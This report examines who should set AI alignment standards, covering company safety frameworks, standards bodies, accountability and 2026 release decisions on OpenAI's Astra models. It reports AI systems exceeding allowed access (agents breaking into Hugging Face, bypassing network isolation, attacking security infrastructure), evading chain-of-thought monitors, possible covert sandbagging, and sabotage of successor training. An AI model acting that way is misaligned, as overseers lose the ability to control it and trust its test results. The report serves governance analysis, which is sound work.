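# Who should set AI alignment standards: international bodies or the companies themselves?

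## What is an alignment standard, and who can set one?

AI alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers, its users or society intend, including when nobody is watching. A standard is a documented, agreed requirement or method that people can use to judge a product, a test or an organisation. An alignment standard therefore gives people a fixed basis for judging a model or its maker.

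The companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models) now write most of these rules themselves. Twelve companies published or updated a frontier safety framework in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence that grew out of the 2023 government summit at Bletchley Park. Such a framework is a company's own policy on which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Most efforts of this kind remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write some of the practices into law. Other possible rule-setters include formal standards bodies, industry associations and groups of governments. People use "alignment", "standard" and "accountability" to mean several different things, so comparing these options requires some care with the terms.

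### Alignment with intentions and alignment with values

Alignment can mean that a system does what its developer or user intends (the narrow sense) or that it acts on values the people it affects could accept (the wide sense). In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) considers six possible targets for alignment, and his objections to them show where the narrow sense is inadequate.

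Gabriel first considers aligning a system with instructions. A system that follows them literally has the same problem as King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that. Gabriel's real example is the computer game CoastRunners, in which an agent trained to maximise its score went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Aligning the system with what the person meant solves this problem, but people can be misinformed or mean harm, and a fast system will encounter situations about which nobody has formed an intention.

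The system could instead infer what people prefer from how they behave. But many different sets of preferences fit the same behaviour, and the data rarely include emergencies. People also choose things that hurt them, and those who have been deprived often learn to want less. The system could follow what a person would want if they were rational and fully informed, which would correct mistaken preferences but leave malicious ones. If it aimed at objective well-being, the fifth target, it would not help people harm themselves, but it might help a thief steal if that were in the thief's interest. The last target is values, where the system does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it.

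Developers have mostly worked at the lower end of this list. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes a heavy reliance on preferences, such as what users click on, and raises the question whether anyone besides the user should count. Alignment researchers have also tended to picture a single human operator, as *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) points out. A standard can't assume a single operator, because it has to cover a product with many users who want different things, as well as bystanders who never agreed to its use.

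Gabriel separates a technical problem (how to build a system that reliably follows given values) from a normative one (which values to give it). He doubts the "simple thesis", his name for the assumption that engineers can solve the first and leave the second for later. Reinforcement learning, the training method he has in mind, rewards an agent for maximising a number over time. This fits utilitarianism, which judges acts by the total happiness they produce, much better than it fits rights, which forbid some acts whatever the total. Training systems to learn values from examples doesn't avoid the problem, because someone must pick the examples. Gabriel's reinforcement learning example is somewhat weaker now, because today's language models, which came after his paper, can at least take in a written rule about rights. But whoever chooses the training texts and the graders still makes part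 of the choice of values, even unintentionally.

In "Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment," Iason Gabriel proposes looking for a fair way to choose principles among people who reasonably disagree, rather than for the true moral theory. He also distinguishes a minimalist aim, which ties AI to some plausible set of values and avoids unsafe outcomes, from a maximalist one, which seeks the best values for a society or the world. Any standard a large committee could agree on would probably be closer to the minimalist aim.

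Alignment is distinct from both safety and security. Bengio and colleagues' glossary treats alignment as a propensity, meaning how a system tends to use its abilities. Safety is the property of being unlikely to cause harm, through misuse or malfunction, so it also depends on how capable the system is and where people use it. Security is resilience to technical interference such as a cyberattack. A model that helps its user build a weapon is aligned with that user's intention but unsafe, while a weak model with bad tendencies may harm nobody. A company can also protect a model perfectly against theft while the model misleads its customers. A rule about server access is therefore not an alignment standard, even if it appears in the same company document as one.

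### Five kinds of standard

Suppose that several parties want to adopt one rule: an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little human oversight) must not switch off the logs through which people monitor it. This is a behaviour requirement, because it concerns what the model itself does. Today such rules appear mainly in a company's behaviour specification, the document in which it states how its model should act and whose instructions take priority. Formal bodies have approached the subject from the side. ISO/IEC's *Standard Framework for Evaluation, Ethical Use, and Interoperability of Large Language Models* (2026) was still at a preliminary stage in January 2026, and its abstract promises test methods, bias mitigation and risk protocols more than rules of conduct for a model. (ISO and IEC are the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical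 Commission, which develop AI standards through a joint subcommittee, SC 42.)

The parties then need a shared vocabulary, so that they agree on what counts as an agent and what counts as switching off a log. A 2026 report from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists common concepts and terminology first among the purposes of AI standards. The main international standard for AI concepts and terminology is ISO/IEC 22989, which dates from 2022. An amendment would add generative AI (ISO/IEC, 2025). Formal comment on it closed in November 2025, and the catalogue entry for the European edition gives a publication date of March 2027.

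A test method specifies how to look for violations: which tasks to set the agent, how many times, with what tools, and how to score the result. IMDA and EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) announced a proposed test method, ISO/IEC 42119-8. It covers benchmarking, which scores systems on a fixed set of tasks, and red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. The two Singapore agencies want results that others can reproduce and compare. They call the document an international standard, but its designation in a law firm's note, Rajah & Tann Asia's *Singapore Puts Forward New International Standard of Testing for Generative AI Systems*, shows that it is a technical specification still in development.

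To set a pass mark, the parties need a performance requirement as well as a testing method. For example, they might require that the agent disable its logs in no more than one of ten thousand test runs (an illustrative figure). *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) gives safety thresholds for frontier AI models as an example and describes them as best suited to countries with a similar appetite for risk. The paper groups measurement with performance because they overlap in practice. Separating them helps in deciding who should set standards, because engineers can settle most of what makes a test sound, but a pass mark determines how much danger other people have to live with.

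Last, a management process standard sets out who in the organisation must run the test, before which releases, who signs off the result, and what happens after a failure. The best-known AI example is ISO/IEC 42001, for which Singapore has set up an accreditation programme. A company can meet this type of standard and still ship a model that switches off its logs, because the certificate covers only the firm's procedures. A careless firm can also produce a well-behaved model by luck.

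These five are a selection. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* adopts a taxonomy by Christopher Thomas and Florian Ostmann that also includes standards for interfaces and networks, which have less to do with alignment. That taxonomy has no separate category for rules about a model's conduct.

### Writing, checking, releasing, punishing

People arguing over who should "set standards" often conflate four jobs: writing the rules, checking compliance, deciding whether to release a system, and punishing violations. One organization can write the rules while another enforces them.

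Checking is usually called conformity assessment, which NIST's *Conformity Assessment* defines as demonstrating that something fulfils specified requirements. An assessment can also find that the requirements are not met. The term covers testing, inspection, certification and accreditation, which confirms that certifiers are competent. BSI, the British standards body, notes that a first, second or third party may carry out the assessment. These terms usually mean the maker, the customer and an independent outsider. In AI, the outsider is a third-party evaluator, an organisation that tests a developer's models or examines its safety practice.

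A developer may hold back a model that passes the required tests, and may release one that fails if the standard is voluntary. To support its decision, it can write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. A regulator could require the same document and make the release decision itself. Penalties can include a fine, a withdrawn certificate, expulsion from an association or a ban on sale, and each requires someone with the power to impose it.

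The table shows what each kind of standard-setter could do. In a multistakeholder process (fourth row), companies, governments, researchers and civil society all take part in making the rules.

| Who | Write the rule | Check compliance | Decide on release | Punish a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A firm | Yes, for its own models | Yes, itself or through a hired evaluator | Yes, unless a law intervenes | Only its own staff and suppliers |
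| An industry group | Yes, for its members | Yes, if members give access | Only if members hand over the decision | Fines or expulsion, if members agree to them |
| A formal standards body | Yes, by consensus | Usually leaves this to separate certifiers | No | No, though a certifier can withdraw a certificate |
| A multistakeholder process | Yes, or it advises those who do | Through a panel, if it has access | Only if a law or contract provides for it | Mostly by publicity |
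| Governments acting together | Yes, by treaty or by citing a standard in law | Yes, through inspectors or public testing institutes | Yes, where national law requires approval | Yes, through national law |

A company can do the first three jobs right away but has little reason to do the fourth to itself. Governments can do all four only after they agree with one another and then pass laws at home.

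It also matters which governments are involved. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* rates three possible groupings on responsiveness, legitimacy and expertise. The first, the ten countries and the European Union that signed the 2024 Seoul Declaration on AI, scores high on responsiveness and expertise but low on legitimacy. The second, built around the United States and China, scores medium on responsiveness and legitimacy and high on expertise. The third, as broad as the membership of SC 42, scores high on legitimacy and low on the other two. These ratings are judgements rather than direct measurements. The third grouping's low score for expertise looks harsh, given that IMDA and EnterpriseSG expected more than 250 AI experts at SC 42's April 2026 meeting, although AI experts don't necessarily know much about frontier models.

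### Accountability

Whoever does these jobs might do them badly, so it matters who can hold them to account. Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability narrowly enough that we can check for it. It is a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, parliament, auditor or professional association. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

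Scholars disagree about whether the possibility of consequences belongs in the definition of accountability, since some would count reporting and debate as enough. Bovens includes it because it separates being held to account from merely handing over information. He says "consequences" rather than "sanctions" to cover bodies such as ombudsmen, who often cannot punish anyone but still obtain redress. The forum also need not act alone. For example, an audit office may expose waste, and parliament then puts pressure on the minister.

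By this definition, transparency is not enough to make a company accountable. A company that publishes its safety framework on a website has informed the public, but no particular forum has the standing to question it. Consultation is not enough either, because it comes before the decision, while accountability in Bovens's sense concerns what the actor has already done. A citizens' panel on how a chatbot should behave may make the resulting rules more legitimate without making the company answerable for breaking them. *Two Concepts of Accountability*, a later paper by Bovens, distinguishes this mechanism from accountability as a virtue, a good quality that people attribute to an organisation. A company that calls itself accountable may well mean that it has this quality.

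Voluntary arrangements can meet this definition. Bovens allows that the obligation can be informal or even self-imposed, as in voluntary audits, so long as the actor is not free to offer whatever account it pleases. A firm could qualify if it bound itself to answer an outside evaluator's questions and stood to lose something from a bad verdict. A standards committee or a group of governments is also an actor, so some forum would have to be able to question it about a standard that turned out to be too weak.

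### A range of arrangements

Most real arrangements fall somewhere between "firm-led" and "collective". At ISO and IEC, national delegations have equal votes, but they commonly include companies' own staff, and *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* quotes a description of standards bodies' decisions as "industry-led and consensus-driven". Participants in another standards body, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, come disproportionately from the United States. The standards bodies themselves want broader participation. ITPro's *Technical standards bodies hope to deliver AI success with ethical development practices* reports that the president of ISO called for government, industry, civil society and academia to work together at the launch of a joint statement from ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations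 agency.

Companies can shape binding rules too. Standards are mostly voluntary, but they become binding when a legislature or regulator refers to them in its rules, so a text that company engineers helped draft can gain the force of law. A legislature can also require a developer to publish its own safety framework and follow it, in which case the state enforces rules that the company chose.

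## How do AI companies write and apply their own safety rules?

Anthropic, maker of the Claude models, adopted the first frontier safety framework in September 2023. OpenAI, maker of ChatGPT, followed that December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. All three have since rewritten their rules. The latest texts are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4; OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2; and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1. They differ in the dangers they cover and in who signs off, but the basic procedure is similar.

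### From a named risk to a published report

A company first chooses which dangers to look for. OpenAI tracks an ability only if the danger it poses is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Bad tax advice from a chatbot would be neither severe nor novel enough to qualify. Anthropic covers such harms in other documents, such as its usage policy.

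The company then sets a capability threshold, usually described in words, at which a model's abilities trigger stronger safeguards or a halt. A model reaches Anthropic's lowest threshold for weapons if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches a higher threshold if it can replace the world-leading specialists (Anthropic thinks there are hundreds) whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon.

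Companies rely on benchmarks, expert-led exercises and judgement, because testing for this directly would mean letting people build the weapon. Anthropic originally specified its tests in advance. In October 2024 it switched to requiring an affirmative case that a model was far enough from the threshold, because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Such a case gets harder to make as models improve. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that this was becoming hard to rule out confidently and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like.

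If a model reaches the threshold, or the company can't show that it hasn't, the company adds safeguards. For weapons risks, Anthropic uses programs called classifiers to screen what goes into and comes out of the model, exempts trusted users, and rewards outsiders who find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals. It also protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief could use them to run the model without the other safeguards.

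The company that wants to sell the model then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Anthropic has to explain whether the benefits justify that risk, and OpenAI asks whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

In the last step, companies usually publish a system card, a report on a model's tests and safeguards, when they release the model. Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on all the models it has released, plus any it uses only internally that pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or of automating research. The company can redact passages but must disclose that it has done so.

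### What the three frameworks cover

Google DeepMind's decision procedure is the hardest of the three to determine. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, says in its summary *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework* that a designated internal body must approve a safety case before Google DeepMind deploys a model broadly.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
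| Latest version | July 2026 | April 2025 | April 2026 |
| Main risks | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned models, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, AI self-improvement | Misuse (including harmful manipulation), misalignment together with automated AI research |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Leadership, on the advice of a Safety Advisory Group | An internal governance body |
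| Who oversees | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | A committee of the board | Little detail |

Cyberattack is one of OpenAI's three categories, but Anthropic's table of thresholds doesn't include it. A model that was exceptionally good at hacking and nothing else would therefore cross a named threshold at OpenAI but not at Anthropic. Anthropic could still hold the model back, because its policy allows it to pause whenever it chooses.

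Anthropic has the most explicit rule on misalignment. It applies when people rely heavily on a model that has wide access to sensitive assets and at least a moderate capacity to pursue goals on its own and to deceive. Anthropic expects this to happen first inside AI companies, where a model could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. Once a model meets the threshold, the policy recommends that any developer make a strong argument that its models will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. The argument can initially rest on the model's limited abilities, but later it would need evidence from monitoring and evidence that the model has no tendency to deceive. Anthropic expects to meet this recommendation itself but doesn't guarantee it, partly because models may learn to detect and manipulate tests.

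OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has no tracked category for loss of control, in which an AI system acts against human direction and people cannot readily stop it. The company treats misalignment mainly as another way that the harms it already tracks could occur. For example, a model that is good at hacking could attack someone without being asked. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, welcomes its attention to misaligned models in internal use but finds the proposed safeguards inadequate and objects that OpenAI doesn't specify how sure it must be that they work. OpenAI does name loss of control in a second document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European rules. OpenAI may define catastrophic risk differently in the two documents, so an outsider has to read both to know what it has promised.

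Google DeepMind had a separate section on misalignment in the September 2025 version of its safety rules, which Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) covered. In April 2026 the company merged that section with the one on automated AI research. The merger makes some sense, because a model that does much of a laboratory's research also has the best opportunity to sabotage it. But a misaligned model could also be dangerous in a bank or a power company, and Anthropic's threshold would more naturally extend to those settings.

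### Who can say no

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the company's policy, approve each Risk Report and any resulting plans to develop or deploy models. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic set up alongside the board, normally receive the decision afterwards. But they must approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the claim that its models add little to the risks that other developers already create. This extra check is sensible because a company racing against competitors will find that claim easy to believe.

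The officer approves releases, interprets the policy, proposes changes to it and receives reports that colleagues have broken it. Other institutions tend to separate these jobs. Anthropic has added some protections. Staff can report to an executive who does not answer to the officer, and complaints about the officer go to at least one board member. At least 200 employees can read the full Risk Report. About once a year, a third party reviews whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether it made good decisions.

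Anthropic must get an outside review of the risks themselves in only two situations. One is when a report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't assess the conclusions. The other is when the Trust asks for a review. The Trust has had that power, and a veto over the choice of reviewer, since April 2026. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish their disagreements as long as they protect confidential information.

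At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the leadership decides, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process. OpenAI's November post *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that staff "may" review their determinations with the advisory group, which leaves it unclear when they must. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a *Financial Times* report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks, but OpenAI says that the team remains.

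Google DeepMind added a governance section to its safety framework in April 2026. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, calls the section thin and finds that the company still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI can each change their safety rules without outside permission. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and record what changed. Axios reports that Google DeepMind updates its framework at least once a year. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise its own framework.

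### Behaviour specifications

Safety frameworks concern severe harm, so companies use a separate behaviour specification to set out how a model should behave in ordinary use, for example when a user asks for something the app's developer has forbidden. This specification is the closest thing they have to a statement of what the model is aligned to.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out a chain of command, which determines whose instructions the model should follow when those of OpenAI, the developer who built the app and the user conflict. It gives three aims: to release models step by step in ways that empower developers and users, to prevent serious harm, and to protect OpenAI from legal and reputational damage. A public body writing the same document would probably leave out the third aim.

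OpenAI has deliberately not told its models to pursue the good of humanity. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, it argues that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, it would end up judging moral questions very broadly. In Gabriel's list of targets, this approach favors intentions over values. OpenAI still makes value choices, though, when it decides whose intentions take priority and which requests the model refuses.

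OpenAI reorganised the document on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation, and it means that a model should work out what users, developers and OpenAI intend and value instead of following instructions literally. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI acknowledged its current models do not yet fully reflect the new text and said it was exploring new training methods. A behaviour specification is therefore a target, and anyone who wants to use one as a standard needs separate evidence of how closely the model follows it.

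Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution, a written set of principles that it uses to shape Claude. The constitution also has a role in security. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic plans to log all its critical AI development work and have AI systems search the logs for signs of trouble, including training data or processes that conflict with the constitution. This could catch an employee or a model trying to train Claude towards some other goal.

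### The release of GPT-6 Astra

In August 2026 OpenAI had to apply the top level of its framework, Critical, for the first time. A model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and develop working exploits for them. It also counts as Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a broad goal. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at High.

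On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which was still in development. Staff had reached this conclusion the night before, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Without waiting for certainty, the company paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls and began monitoring all uses of the model as an agent, including in training. A Critical model requires safeguards during development as well as before release, because it could do damage before it is released.

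OpenAI had recent reason to take that possibility seriously because its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July. Astra was not involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models that the company intended to release. OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

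OpenAI classed Astra as Critical on 1 September, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. In exercises led by experts, it broke out of a well-defended browser and took over the computer's command line. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

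Whether this amounts to "many" critical systems is a matter of judgement, but OpenAI chose the stricter label. It had more discretion over the label's practical effect, because the framework allows the release of a Critical model if the safeguards are good enough, and the company decided that they were.

Its case covered two routes to harm: malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself. In one set of tests that used jailbreaks to seek forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some attempts still got past the model's own refusals, so OpenAI kept classifiers as a further safeguard. It also initially limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported. To test for unauthorised actions, OpenAI drew on the Hugging Face incident,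 giving the models extremely hard hacking tasks and watching whether they would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of tests that simulated the original environment, while Astra never did.

This is a striking improvement, but the company ran the test itself and already knew about this kind of failure. The system card that OpenAI released with Astra on 3 September contains less comfortable findings. OpenAI's *Safety Overview* reports that Astra-class models could evade the monitors that read their chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. This evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade the monitors. The company also considered whether Astra might sandbag, or deliberately perform badly on a test. If it did so covertly, OpenAI concedes in a passage of the card that Transformer quotes,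 "we would likely be unable to catch it." That weakens every reassuring test result to some degree, including the one from the trap.

### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that the company had shelved it after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI wrote in November that it holds back models like GPT-6.1 Astra when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

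The 2025 framework's categories cover only a model's abilities, but the reported problem with GPT-6.1 was how it tended to behave. In August, OpenAI had begun to require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour and had written that it needed an approach that went beyond the existing framework. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the same day as the Reuters story, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases as a goal and said that OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify the practice. OpenAI therefore seems to have held back a model under a standard that it was still writing.

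By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to employee use, and again before public release. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes new safeguards in a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

The two Astra decisions count in favour of company rules, since OpenAI accepted delays that cost it money and that no regulator appears to have ordered. But they also show how much depends on the people in charge, because different managers could have seen the same test results and released GPT-6.1 without clearly breaking any rule in the published framework.

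### Access, speed and revision

Companies have constant access to their models, even during training, an advantage no outside body can easily copy. OpenAI's monitoring begins with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. In the most serious cases, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors. An outside body could require such a system and inspect its records, but it would have to work inside the company to run one.

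Companies can also act quickly. OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra within a day of concluding that the model might be Critical, and it reached a final classification 25 days later. When a model in training bypassed its network isolation on 20 September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It has also built a control that can halt further output from research models within 35 seconds. Formal standards bodies are much slower, as the timetable for ISO/IEC's generative AI amendment shows, but the comparison is a little unfair because rules that must be applied quickly often don't have to be written quickly. A slow committee could write a rule that gives someone else the power to stop a training run immediately.

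The argument for quick revision is stronger where nobody yet knows how to write the rule. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy, five of them between February and July 2026. Some changes corrected requirements that had worked badly. For example, Anthropic extended the interval between full evaluations from three months to six after finding that the shorter interval led teams to test often instead of testing well. It has also had to clarify its threshold for automated AI research more than once. In April 2026 it specified that doubling the rate of progress meant progress in AI capabilities, not in researchers' productivity. In July it decided that the threshold would not apply if AI tools were greatly speeding up research but overall progress stayed level because other sources of progress had slowed. It also admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A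 legislature that had put the first wording into law would have had to repeat the legislative process to change it.

Lawmakers have benefited from this trial and error. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that company frameworks were a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. But a company can use the same freedom to remove a rule that has become burdensome. In its February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic removed its original promise to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place.

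## Have companies kept to their own rules, and to whom do they answer?

Researchers have scored AI companies on what they promise and what they can show they did. Counting violations would reveal little, because a company that can rewrite its safety rules rarely needs to break them. The researchers' scores cover many firms but depend mostly on what the firms choose to publish. Two episodes from 2026 show more closely how companies behave when a rule becomes burdensome or a safeguard fails. In one, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and in the other, models belonging to OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' systems during tests.

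### Promises on paper

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks of twelve AI companies with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scores each company from 0 to 100% on each of 65 weighted criteria, which cover identifying, analysing and treating risks and governing the whole process, and gives the reasoning for each score. Firm promises ("we will") score higher than discretionary ones ("we may consider").

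Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. These scores are less bad than they look, because the criteria describe an ideal drawn from industries with decades of practice. A fairer yardstick is 54%, the score a company would get if it copied the best provision in existing company frameworks for every criterion, but no company comes near that.

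The companies were particularly weak at defining how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI describes severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but neither it nor any other company states what probability of such harm it would accept. Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on looking for kinds of risk they hadn't already listed, and the median score for measures against loss of control was 6%.

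Eight of the twelve AI companies scored zero for an executive risk officer, and seven scored zero for internal audit. Some of the other gaps may exist because nobody yet knows how to fill them, but that excuse is much weaker for governance, since banks and airlines have long had risk officers and internal auditors.

Because Stelling and colleagues graded written policies, a careful firm with a terse policy could score below a careless firm with a detailed one. They also couldn't tell whether a company had set its thresholds at the right level. Their organisation, SaferAI, helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. Readers can check the published reasoning for favouritism, but it is still awkward for an assessor to grade a text it worked on.

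The study does include examples of companies breaking their commitments. Six companies that promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish a framework had not done so, among them Mistral and Zhipu AI. xAI, the maker of Grok, committed to sharing its evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card (another term for a system card).

Other cases are harder to classify. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on cyber tests when it came out in July 2025. The final framework, published the following month, left those thresholds out. The draft wasn't binding, but the timing looks bad. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework replaced the names of three internal councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function" and allowed the company to consider how much risk its models add to what competitors already create. Stelling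 and colleagues point out that companies sometimes simplify a public text while tightening their internal practices. Unless the company explains a change, outsiders can't tell whether it has loosened its rules or only simplified the text.

### Evidence of compliance

In July 2023 seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as safety testing, security and public reporting. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for public evidence from each company up to the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored all 16 companies on every indicator. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

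The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The first seven signatories averaged 69.0% and the eight that followed averaged 44.6%. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other companies. Membership may make companies more careful, but the members are also mostly large developers with plenty of staff to write reports.

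Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. They also report that no company scored above two thirds, so with eleven zeros, only the lower average is possible. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they had an arrangement for sharing non-public safety information with the government.

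A company could score zero in this study without breaking its promise, because a zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to report publicly, and a firm has good reasons not to describe its security in detail. Some high scores are equally unreliable. The average for watermarking was 92.2%, partly because companies that don't make images or audio passed automatically. Meta received a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

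The White House created no mechanism for checking whether the companies kept their promises, so eighteen months after the first signatures, a group of researchers still couldn't establish whether many of the commitments had made any difference. That is a poor result for accountability, whatever the companies were doing in private.

### Expert grades

In the most recent assessment, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026, and five companies also answered a survey. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got higher than a D+ for existential safety, which covers companies' plans for the most extreme risks.

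The panel considered more kinds of evidence than Stelling and colleagues did, including test results, safety research and how companies responded to incidents. But each expert decided how to weight that evidence, and the institute keeps the individual grades confidential. Companies can also earn credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, though a company could reasonably disagree with the statement and still run a safe laboratory.

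| Company | Framework text: Stelling and colleagues | White House commitments: Wang and colleagues | Expert grade: Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 80.0% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | 83.3% | C |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 20% | 76.7% | C |
| Meta | 21% | 66.7% | D+ |
| Microsoft | 18% | 73.3% | Not graded |
| xAI | 16% | Did not sign | F |

Anthropic and OpenAI lead on all three measures, so the ranking at the top is fairly robust. The absolute scores vary with the standard used. Anthropic gets 80% when the standard is a set of loosely worded promises and 34% when it is nuclear-style risk management. A single score therefore can't prove that self-regulation works or that it doesn't, because it mostly reflects the choice of standard.

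### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy tied each level of dangerous ability to a set of safeguards called an AI Safety Level. In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, the company explained that if its models improved faster than its safeguards, the policy implicitly required it to pause training more powerful models until the safeguards caught up. In October 2024 Anthropic restated the rule as a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

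This promise was always weaker than it sounded. Stelling and colleagues scored the last version containing it only 50% on its rule for halting development, partly because the wording on deployment was weak. They also pointed to an escape clause under which Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer had released an equally dangerous model without them. Well before the change, a critic commenting on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* argued that the policy didn't strictly require a pause and that Anthropic was unlikely to make one.

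Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will try to promote the industry-wide recommendations but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

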